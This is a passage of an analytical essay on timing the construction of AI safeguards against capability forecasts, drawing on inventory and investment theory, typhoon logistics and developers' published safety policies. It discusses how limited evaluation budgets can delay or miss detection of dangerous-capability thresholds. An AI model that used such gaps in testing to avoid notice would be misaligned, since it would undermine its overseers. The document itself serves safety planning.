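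A normal curve can give the wrong date when a forecast has two possible trends. In the earlier example, the forecaster gave a 10% chance to a fast trend that crosses around month 18 and a 90% chance to a slow one that crosses around month 35. A normal curve with the same mean and spread puts the date by which a crossing has a 10% chance at month 23.4, but adding up the probabilities for the two trends puts it at month 21.0. The date is also very sensitive to the accepted risk. At 15% it moves to month 25.4, because the fast trend then accounts for most of the accepted risk and the planner is mainly guarding against an early crossing on the slow trend. With a forecast like this, the planner should work directly with the probability of a crossing by each date instead of using z.

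### A start rule for periodic reviews

Few organisations can update their forecasts continuously. Suppose a developer reviews its forecasts every r months and can start a project only at a review. The *start rule* is then to begin work at a review if the probability of a crossing within the next L + r months exceeds the critical ratio.

The calculation includes the review interval because a planner who doesn't start today can't start for another r months. Work that begins at the next review ends L + r months from now, so the planner has to be willing to go without protection until then. Inventory managers make the same allowance when they order periodically. Zijm and Van Houtum describe such a system, in which the reorder level has to cover uncertain demand over the full lead time plus one period.

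With a 12-month lead time and quarterly reviews, the period is 15 months. Here is how a series of reviews might go in the worked example, with a forecast that moves a little each time:

| Review | Forecast crossing | Forecast distance | Chance of crossing within 15 months | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 36 | 36 months | 1.3% | Wait |
| Month 3 | Month 36 | 33 months | 2.1% | Wait |
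| Month 6 | Month 34 | 28 months | 4.8% | Wait |
| Month 9 | Month 35 | 26 months | 6.8% | Wait |
| Month 12 | Month 33 | 21 months | 17% | Begin |

The safeguard the developer begins in month 12 will be ready in month 24, with a 7.6% chance of being late. Based on what the developer knew in month 12, waiting for the review in month 15 would have raised that chance to 17%.

Less frequent reviews require an earlier start. For the same safeguard, work starts under the rule when the expected crossing is 21.0 months away with monthly reviews, 23.8 with quarterly reviews, 28.0 with half-yearly reviews and 36.2 with yearly reviews. With continuous re-forecasting, work would also start at 36.2 months for a safeguard that takes twice as long to build.

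A planner who can start work between reviews can partly avoid this problem. If the forecast distance is 22 months at a quarterly review, the 10% date is 13.7 months away, so the planner could schedule a 12-month project to begin in seven weeks. The rule's warning is still correct, because the work has to begin before the next review.

The rule starts work slightly earlier than it would if the only aim were to minimise average cost. Waiting until the next review moves the ready date from L to L + r months away. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of a crossing before the ready date, averaged over that interval, is below the critical ratio. The rule uses the probability at the end of the interval, where it is highest. With quarterly reviews, using the average would mean starting at about 21.7 months instead of 23.8. The stricter version suits planners who have promised to keep the risk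 below a stated level, and the average suits those who only want to minimise cost. Neither version includes the value of waiting for news, which can justify a somewhat later start.

### METR's one-month threshold

The forecasts for one-month software tasks show what these formulas mean for actual dates. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, 167 hours, partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They also reasoned that new employees become useful after about a month, so an AI with that time horizon might be able to learn its way around an organisation as they do. They could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

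Suppose a safeguard has to be working when models reach this threshold, and that they reach it in September 2027, as projected. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 was 27 hours, so the horizon still has to grow about sixfold, and the trend may change before it does.

METR's January 2026 re-forecast contained three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went. Counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, they give these crossing dates and latest starts, with no margin:

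| Data used | Doubling time | Projected crossing | Latest start, 24-month safeguard | Latest start, 12-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | July 2026 | July 2027 |

If the September 2027 projection is right, work on a safeguard that takes 24 months had to start by September 2025, four months before METR published the re-forecast that pointed to that date. Someone who received the better forecast in January 2026 could only try to finish the work faster, but still had about seven months to start a 12-month safeguard on time.

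The forecast available in September 2025 would probably have led the planner of the slower safeguard to wait. A later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper put the central date at mid-2029 and the bottom of the 80% interval at mid-2028, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier crossing. A planner with a 10% critical ratio would have started in mid-2026 to finish by mid-2028, about nine months after the projected crossing. The paper's alternative forecast, based on the faster trend since 2024, put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, so a planner who believed it would have started at once.

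Adding a margin makes the start dates much earlier. The worked example's error curve still applies at a faster rate of progress if shocks have grown in the same proportion, as they tend to across technologies. On that curve, a planner who accepts a 10% risk starts a 24-month safeguard 36.2 months before the expected crossing. If the crossing is expected in September 2027, the start date is around the beginning of September 2024, half a year before METR introduced the time horizon. The 12-month safeguard should have started in mid-January 2026, two weeks before the re-forecast came out. A developer that applied the start rule to the new figures, with quarterly reviews, would have found nearly a one-in-four chance of a crossing within 15 months and started immediately, at a risk of about 11%.

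In December 2026, nine months remain before the projected crossing. A safeguard that takes 12 months to build, if started then, would be ready in December 2027, three months too late. A six-month safeguard would be ready in June 2027, but on the worked example's curve there is about a 20% chance that the crossing will happen before then. To keep the risk at 10%, the planner needs a safeguard that takes no more than four and a half months to build.

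Even that may be too generous, because the curve leaves out any error in METR's present measurements. The possible factor-of-2.3 error that ErnestScribbler found equals 4.3 months of progress at the current doubling time. If an error of that size is typical, the planner has less than two months of building time left at a 10% risk.

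## Start now, wait, or start in stages

Under the start rule, a planner begins work as soon as the chance of an early crossing gets too high. The rule doesn't account for what the planner could learn by waiting a little longer. Sometimes the planner would learn that the work is unnecessary or that the safeguard needs a different design.

### What waiting is worth

Economists treat the freedom to invest later as an option, much like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. They call the value of this freedom the *option value* of waiting. Bloom (2013), in *Fluctuations in Uncertainty*, gives the example of a supermarket chain that owns an empty plot but doesn't know whether a nearby housing development will go ahead. Building now would be an expensive mistake if the houses never came, but if the chain waits, it can build once the houses are certain. Bloom traces the idea to work in the 1980s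 and 1990s by Bernanke, by McDonald and Siegel, and by Dixit and Pindyck, among others.

*Invest or Exit?* (2019) lists three conditions under which greater uncertainty justifies a longer wait: the investment is irreversible, the uncertainty resolves gradually, and the investor is free to postpone. Work on a safeguard usually meets the first, because a developer can't recover the staff time it has spent. It partly meets the second, since new models provide some new evidence every few months. It meets the third only until the latest safe start. Bloom points out that a firm loses the option to wait when it is in a race, such as to launch a product before its rivals. A planner with a slow safeguard is also in a race, because the safeguard has to be ready before the crossing date.

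Suppose a developer can start building a $10 million safeguard today or at a review in six months. There is a 30% chance that progress is fast and the crossing comes in month 18. Otherwise progress is slow, and the crossing comes so late that the developer would have to rebuild the safeguard from scratch, losing any money spent now. At the review, the developer will learn whether progress is fast or slow. Each month without protection after the crossing costs $5 million.

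If the safeguard takes 12 months to build, beginning today costs $10 million whatever happens. A developer that waits spends nothing if progress is slow. If progress is fast, it spends $10 million and finishes in month 18, just in time. Its average cost is therefore $3 million. Longer lead times change the answer:

| Lead time | Average cost of beginning today | Average cost of waiting for the review |
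|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $10.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 15 months | $10.0 million | $7.5 million |
| 18 months | $10.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 24 months | $19.0 million | $21.0 million |

Waiting has a lower average cost than starting now only if the lead time is under about 16.7 months. At 15 months, a developer that only wants to keep its average cost down should therefore wait. But waiting also brings a 30% chance of three months without protection, so a developer that has promised to keep that risk below 10% cannot wait. Under the start rule with a critical ratio of 10%, it would begin today.

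The example favors waiting because it assumes the review always settles the question. If the review has only a 50% chance of settling it, and the developer starts work in month 6 whenever it doesn't, the average cost of waiting to start the 15-month safeguard rises to $11 million, which makes starting today cheaper. For the 12-month safeguard, waiting is still much cheaper because a six-month delay doesn't reduce protection.

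In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world is very unlikely to resolve until the change is upon us. If Ord is right, planners should expect many reviews to settle little. Reviews of a narrower threshold, such as one-month software tasks, should be more informative because it is easier to track.

### Why long projects weaken the case for delay

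McDonald and Siegel established the standard result that uncertainty discourages irreversible investment. Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014) explain this result in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*: a firm in a more volatile market waits for a higher price before it invests. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) found that uncertainty can instead encourage investment when projects take a long time to complete.

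Bloom explains the mechanism with the example of a company developing a drug. If the drug proves unsafe, the company can cancel it and lose only what it has spent so far. If demand is high, the company earns more, with no upper limit. A wider range of outcomes therefore raises the possible gain without raising the possible loss, but only for a company that has already begun. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* likewise treats the delay between deciding on a project and completing it as a period in which the project can be abandoned.

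The safeguard example works the same way if the developer spreads the $10 million evenly over the project and cancels at the review if progress is slow. For the 15-month safeguard, the developer then loses $4 million in the slow case, and the average cost of starting today falls from $10 million to $5.8 million. Waiting costs $7.5 million, so starting today becomes the better choice. The lead time at which the two options cost the same falls from 16.7 months to 14.

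In this example, making the dates more uncertain strengthens the case for starting now. The fast crossing moves from month 18 to month 15, and the slow one moves later. A developer that starts today still finishes in time if progress is fast and still cancels if progress is slow, so its average cost stays at $5.8 million. A developer that waits is now six months late in the fast case, which raises its average cost to $12 million.

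Long projects can differ from short ones even when neither can be cancelled. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies an electric utility that has to meet uncertain demand and cannot abandon a plant once begun. The utility pays for each unit of idle capacity and each unit of unmet demand, much as a safeguard planner loses by being early or late. When a plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty makes the utility wait longer and then build a larger plant. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible costs it slightly hastens construction and makes the plants smaller. If the lag is long enough and the utility doesn't discount future costs, it should follow the same plan as it would with no uncertainty.

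*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and finds that uncertainty always discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, rising uncertainty at first makes firms wait for higher profits, but beyond some point it makes them willing to invest at lower ones.

These reversals are a weak argument for starting early. Aid and colleagues note that they occur only for particular ranges of costs and growth rates, and the effects are very small. In a later version of the utility study, multiplying the uncertainty by five moved the point at which the utility invests by only 1%. The more dependable finding is that a long lag removes most of the usual reason for delay.

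In Aid and colleagues' own model of electricity investment, a mistake about the long-run trend in demand does much more harm than a mistake about its volatility if plants take a long time to build, but volatility matters more if they are quick to build. By analogy, a planner whose AI safeguard takes two years to build should worry most about extending the wrong curve, while a planner whose safeguard takes three months should worry more about shocks and measurement error.

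### The arguments for early and late work

Waiting can also make the work better. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared planning for distant dangers to being nearsighted, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same job easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

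That estimate concerned dangers that Ord, based on a survey of AI experts, expected to lie mostly 25 to 35 years ahead. A developer with a stated threshold and a 36-month forecast has a much clearer idea of what it is preparing for, but it may still be wrong about which hardware it will use or how people will misuse its models.

Now that AI can do much of the programming, there is a stronger case for waiting for better tools, but those tools also make the crossing come sooner. Suppose a crossing is 24 months away and a safeguard takes 12 months to build, so the planner can wait up to 12 months before starting. If AI doubles the speed of both, the crossing is 12 months away and the safeguard takes six months, so the planner can wait only six months. If AI does not speed up the safeguard because it depends on hiring staff and waiting for hardware, it still takes 12 months and the planner has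 to begin at once.

Ord also gives reasons to start early. Some early work sets the direction of later work, and changing direction does more good the sooner it happens. For example, a developer designing a new data centre can include strong security in the plans, whereas adding it afterwards may mean replacing equipment. Training and better organisation also bring benefits for longer if they come early. Other early work increases the number of people available later. Ord suggests that one hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, but warns that rapid growth may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

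Some work also has to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many builders there are. Research can have a similar *serial depth*, meaning a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Ord was least sure about this argument, because examples from business suggested that such chains need a head start of a couple of years at most. That is little reason to begin 30 years ahead, but a good reason to begin work on a safeguard that takes 24 months to develop before its exact target is clear.

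Another reason to start early is to protect against an early crossing. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because everyone would be least prepared for an early arrival. But Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in this direction and neglected projects that take five years or more to pay off. Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years away and about a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years. A project that needs five years therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of being too late.

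This calculation depends heavily on the forecast. Using the AI Futures Project's November forecasts would reduce a slow project's expected benefit considerably more. Even then, a slow project may be the best choice if its benefit would be several times larger than that of the quick alternatives.

Most of these arguments concern different kinds of work, so they conflict less than they appear to. Nearsightedness is mainly a problem for specialised work. Ord observes that general resources such as money, influence and skilled people keep their value when the target changes, and the reasons for starting early apply mainly to building these resources. In 2014 he recommended building them first and leaving most specialised work until later, apart from early research that helps to choose a direction or attract support.

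### Starting in stages

A planner can apply the same idea to a single safeguard by starting the slow, general and cheap parts early and delaying the parts that depend on the exact form of the threat. The hospital network, for example, can list all its software now and learn to install security updates quickly, which would help against any attacker. It can wait to build defences against a particular kind of AI attack until it knows what those attacks look like.

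The safeguard in the worked example takes 12 months of work, the forecast crossing is in month 36, and the accepted risk is 10%. In this illustration, six months of the work are general and cost $2 million, and the other six are specific and cost $8 million. A developer that treats the work as a single project commits the full $10 million in month 16, when the forecast crossing is 19.7 months away.

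A developer that works in stages might do the general part between months 6 and 12. That leaves only six months of lead time, so the developer can put off the specific part until the crossing is 11.2 months away, around month 25. The typical date error when it makes the larger commitment falls from 6.0 months to 4.1. During the eight and a half months of delay, the forecast date will typically have moved by about 4.4 months, and the developer can adjust its plans before it spends the $8 million. It will also have seen several more models and may know more about what the safeguard has to stop.

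Staging also helps if the crossing comes early. Suppose that in month 12 a surprising model moves the forecast crossing from 24 months away to 10. The developer with a single project has not begun, and even if it starts at once, it has about a 70% chance of being late. The developer that staged its work has finished the general part and needs only six more months, so its chance of being late is about 14%. Both figures use the worked example's error curve, which may understate the error just after a surprise.

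In stages, the general part begins ten months earlier than it would in the single project, so some of the $2 million may be wasted. Stopping between stages can also cause delays. If the team moves to other work and needs two months to get going again, the specific part has to begin 14.0 months before the expected crossing instead of 11.2. The developer then loses almost three of the eight and a half months it had gained.

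Some uncertainties only shrink once work begins. Crouzet and Eberly point out that a drug company has to run trials to learn whether a drug works. In such cases, greater uncertainty can increase investment, because the company can use the first results to decide whether to continue. Similarly, a developer has to try restricting access to its model weights to learn how much this slows its researchers, or how long the full security project will take. A small first stage can therefore improve the estimate of the lead time, which the start rule otherwise treats as known.

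Starting in stages helps much less when the slowest part of a safeguard is also the most specific. Suppose a developer needs a purpose-built secure data centre whose design depends on which chips future models will use. Finishing the general work early barely shortens the remaining lead time, so the developer has to either commit to a design based on a distant forecast or pay more for one that it can adapt.

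### Typhoons and tipping points

Relief agencies face the same choice, with less time to make it, when a storm approaches. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (Kilb, Bienstock and Newman, 2026) models when to send supplies to the Philippines before Typhoon Noru in September 2022. Supplies sent early could end up in the wrong place or in the storm's path, while waiting could allow a better forecast but might mean the supplies didn't arrive in time. Between 49 hours and one hour before landfall, the forecast landfall moved about 70 miles, and the area where the storm might strike narrowed from roughly 220 miles wide to 110.

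Water from the United States took 24 hours to reach the storage sites. Kilb and colleagues compared five dispatch times, scoring each by the expected hours to complete deliveries, plus any hours by which the supplies would arrive late, plus the percentage of demand left unmet. Lower scores are better:

| Dispatch before landfall | Delivery time | Lateness | Unmet demand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
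| 49 hours | 106 hours | 0 hours | 29% | 135 |
| 37 hours | 98 hours | 0 hours | 28% | 127 |
| 25 hours | 75 hours | 0 hours | 20% | 96 |
| 13 hours | 71 hours | 11 hours | 15% | 97 |
| 1 hour | 66 hours | 23 hours | 9% | 98 |

The best time was 25 hours before landfall, the last of the five that still allowed the water to arrive before the storm. Shelter supplies from Australia took only 12 hours to arrive, and sending them 13 hours before landfall gave faster delivery and less unmet demand than sending them earlier. The shorter delivery time allowed the agency to act on a better forecast, and a safeguard that took less time to prepare would have the same advantage.

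The last three scores for water are almost equal, so the choice among those three options depends on how the agency weighs an hour of delay against a percentage point of unmet demand. Kilb and colleagues leave that judgement to the agency. Sending supplies much too early was clearly worse.

The best dispatch times leave a margin of only an hour because the typhoon model assumes that the time of landfall is known and only the place is uncertain. Someone planning AI safeguards is unsure both what form a threat will take, which is comparable to the place of landfall, and when it will arrive. Uncertainty about the form is a reason to delay the parts of a safeguard that depend on it, while uncertainty about the date is a reason to add a margin.

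Climate *tipping points* are closer to AI thresholds in this respect. These are levels of warming or emissions beyond which part of the climate, such as an ocean current, changes abruptly to a new state that may be hard to reverse. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, separate two delays that use up a warning. If a warning comes at time t, people take τ_dec to decide what to do and then τ_act to put it into practice, so the action takes effect at

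t + τ_dec + τ_act

A safeguard planner should count approval time as part of the lead time. If a developer's board takes three months to approve a 12-month project, the effect is the same as a three-month overrun. On the worked example's curve, the board has to start considering the project 23.8 months before the expected crossing. Approving the early stages in advance removes some of this delay.

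Du Plessis and colleagues also observe that if an action has benefits and no downsides, people should take it without waiting for a warning. Few safeguards meet that standard, but the general preparations with the smallest downsides come close, and planners don't need an accurate crossing date to justify them. For actions with larger downsides, Du Plessis and colleagues point to *adaptive pathways*, a family of planning methods that keep several responses open and adjust them as conditions change.

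A late response can sometimes still work. Some climate systems could briefly cross a tipping point without undergoing the full change, if people reversed the warming quickly enough. Similarly, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model might limit the harm by withdrawing the model soon afterward, unless someone has already stolen the weights.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because the error curve is harder for AI planners to learn. Weather forecasters can check their methods against many storms, and Kilb and colleagues could take their probabilities from a European forecasting centre. AI planners have only a few, closely related capability-threshold crossings to learn from, and their forecasts narrow less reliably as the date approaches.

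Climate researchers share part of this problem. Du Plessis and colleagues write that nobody can establish how reliable warnings of real tipping points are, because the outcome becomes clear only after the change. Researchers therefore test their methods largely on simulations, including some in which no tipping occurs. If they tested only on systems that tipped, they would learn how often their methods warned of a change but not how often they gave false alarms. AI forecasters risk overlooking false alarms in the same way when they test their methods on benchmarks that models went on to master and leave out abilities that stalled.

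Simulations are a weaker substitute when forecasting AI, because no established physics constrains them. For example, the speed-up that the AI Futures Project's forecasters inferred in November had looked very unlikely in the project's simulations. A planner who decides to wait therefore can't know in advance how much the forecast will improve, and should set a date to begin even if no useful news has arrived.

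## How developers' policies and the law decide when to begin

A rule for when to start building a safeguard needs a capability forecast, a lead time and an accepted risk of being late. Published safety policies rarely contain all three. Most specify when a safeguard has to be working and leave the developer to decide when to start building it.

### What triggers the work

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A developer bound by such a rule has to hold back a finished model if the safeguards aren't ready, so it has good reason to start work on them early, but the rule doesn't set a start date.

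Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Most of the policy's thresholds describe what models can do, but the threshold for automating AI research can also be met by a forecast, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress.

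Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The main sections of the policy give no times for building safeguards, but the company keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* follows one of these goals from start to finish. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop an in-house way of finding *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. The company had warned that progress on this kind of research problem may be hard to predict. It finished on October 6, after seven and a half months instead of the planned ten and a half.

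OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels of measured capability, High and Critical, in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, and also during development for a model that reaches Critical. Reaching High gives OpenAI some warning that Critical may be next, but the framework has no lower level that would give similar warning of High.

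Google DeepMind does have such a level. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework places an *alert threshold* below each capability threshold, to flag when a model might cross the capability threshold before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This comes closer to a start rule than anything in the other two companies' policies, but the alert covers the gap between tests, and a safeguard can take much longer to build.

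The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Of these four documents, only the Code requires forecasts of dates. A developer that signs its safety chapter divides severe risks into tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

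Signatories also describe the safeguards that each tier will need, but the Code does not require them to say how long those safeguards take to build. A developer could forecast that a model will reach a tier in nine months and list a safeguard that takes 12 months to build, without having to notice the mismatch. The Code requires a review of the whole framework at least once a year, with lighter tests of models in between. A developer that starts projects only at the yearly review has to begin much earlier, as in the worked example.

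| Document | What triggers safeguards | Review | Lead time stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Measured capability, or expected progress for AI research | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | No, but some roadmap goals have target dates |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Measured capability | Tests of major new models | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Measured capability, with an alert below it | Regular tests | No |
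| EU Code, July 2025 | Risk tiers, with a forecast date for the next one | At least yearly, with lighter tests in between | No |

None of the four specifies an acceptable probability that a safeguard will be late. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that AI companies did not seem to have clear limits on how much risk they would accept, whereas many other industries do. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight at most once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide on an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A company that did this would have much of what it needs to choose a critical ratio.

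Koessler and colleagues also compare capability and training compute as triggers. Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but developers can forecast it early because they decide how much to use before training begins. The paper therefore recommends compute as a first filter to pick out models that need closer attention. This makes compute more useful for deciding when to start preparing than for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

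### Early-warning levels

An *early-warning level* is a level of ability, below the capability threshold, at which a developer begins work on safeguards. The time this leaves before models reach the threshold is the distance between the two levels divided by the rate of progress.

Suppose the threshold is a task time horizon of 167 hours and the early-warning level is a quarter of that, about 42 hours. Models have two doublings to go when they reach it. The time this buys depends on how fast they improve, and on how long the developer takes to notice:

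| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time from early-warning level to threshold | 14.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Time left if quarterly tests just miss the warning | 11.0 months | 4.2 months |
| Time left if half-yearly tests just miss the warning | 8.0 months | 1.2 months |

The faster rate, which Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, nearly halves the time from warning to threshold. With quarterly tests, the time left in the worst case falls by more than half, because the delay in testing stays the same. In that case, a safeguard that takes nine months to prepare would be ready two months early at the slower rate and almost five months late at the faster one.

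A developer can avoid this by defining the early-warning level as a number of months' warning and recalculating the corresponding ability at every review. To get 14 months of warning at the faster rate, the level has to be about 11 hours, which public models have already passed. A planner who uses an early-warning level therefore does not need to forecast a date, but still needs to forecast the rate of progress.

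Anthropic's first policy required tests to give warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up away from a threshold, as a safety buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It had no techniques for predicting the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was small because ability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need numerical predictions later.

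An example in Anthropic's current policy shows how long such a buffer might last. The policy measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. In the example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about 9.8 months. If progress is twice as fast, the yearly gain is 81-fold and the buffer lasts 4.9 months.

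In the same October 2024 update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six. It wanted to avoid rushed work, having finished one round three days late to do it properly. The longer interval allows better tests, but the extra three months also give models time to improve by 0.4 doublings at the slower rate and 0.8 at the faster one.

### Warning signs that come earlier

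A developer can also track a measure that changes before the ability it is worried about appears. Anthropic notes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated AI research, but the policy does not include any. One possible measure is how much AI speeds up the developer's own researchers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the speed of algorithmic progress should rise well before overall progress doubles. In Anthropic's example, doubling overall progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If training compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient that year instead of three times. Because 27 is three cubed, algorithmic progress has to run at three times its old speed. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

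Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work speeds up algorithmic progress by less. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster with the same computing power requires four to nine times the labour, the square of the speedup. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which leads Cotra to a very uncertain estimate of about ten times.

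If this is roughly right, a developer could begin preparing when its researchers are working three or four times as fast. This speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but such reports can be unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not automate research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked the company to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

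### When tests notice too late

Testing for dangerous abilities gets more expensive as models improve. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) builds on Bova's earlier work with Di Stefano and Han to estimate how much a limited budget could delay the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold.

The model uses METR's data, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, to predict AI ability at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. In the same data, doubling the time a task takes a human roughly doubles the cost of running an AI on it. Bova defines a full evaluation as one that covers every level of difficulty, from tasks the AI completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. If the money runs out, the tester drops the hardest tasks first.

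Because cost rises in proportion to task length, the longest, hardest tasks take up most of the budget. A tester with half the money for a full evaluation can afford tasks only up to a little over half the length of the longest. The cost of a full evaluation rises with AI ability, and at the recent rate of progress it would grow about tenfold a year.

Bova simulated many evaluations with different budgets and compared two ways of scoring them to detect when an AI crosses a threshold of about 12 days of human work. METR's curve-fitting method detected the crossing at about the right time even with a very limited budget. The other method, a weighted percentage of tasks solved, resembles how many developers report results. It detected the crossing late or not at all unless the evaluation had nearly the full budget, because without the hardest tasks even a very capable AI could not score highly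 enough.

METR's method probably performs worse in practice than in these simulations. The simulated AIs succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that METR's method fits, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for real models rises unevenly with task length. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also very imprecise because there were too few hard tasks. The results for the percentage score may also be too favourable, because Bova's measure of the typical delay excludes the worst cases, in which the tester never notices the crossing.

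A developer should add the typical detection delay to the lead time, just as it would add the time its board takes to approve a project.

### The biology safeguards of 2025

Two developers had to decide in 2025 whether their models could help people make biological weapons. Both acted before they were sure.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of protections for models that crossed a capability threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its teams were already building the protections against misuse, which included programs that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not determined whether it had.

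The safeguards were therefore in development for at least seven months. If Anthropic had waited to begin until it confirmed that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have had to withhold the model for about that long or release it without the safeguards. Acting when it could no longer rule out a crossing also gave it some protection against measurement error, because that point comes before a crossing can be confirmed. The gap between the two is largest when the tests are least precise.

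OpenAI gave more public warning. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. On June 18 it said it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It first applied its safeguards for that level on July 17, when it released ChatGPT agent, again as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold.

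OpenAI could prepare its own safeguards while it was developing the model, so the short gap between June and July did it no harm. However, a health agency that began preparing after the June announcement had only 29 days, and even one that acted on the February warning had less than five months. A developer's announcement that it expects to cross a threshold is useful to others only if it leaves them enough time to prepare.

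### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic based its declaration of November 10, 2026 more openly on a forecast. In a filing for its planned share offering, the company said it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

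*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing changed over two weeks. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it might meet the threshold imminently. Eight days later, the company had met the threshold. The day before, it had published a technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

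The threshold requires progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. A benchmark trend can show this only after the research has produced several models. The policy allows for expectations, so the company can act before then.

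METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews between August 12 and October 29. They found that Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their overall judgement was a speed-up of about two times, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

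An early-warning level that gave 12 months' warning at the old pace would give a little over nine months at 1.3 times that pace, but only four months at three times that pace.

METR offered two explanations for why the speed-up looks smaller when measured across all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. The unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer.

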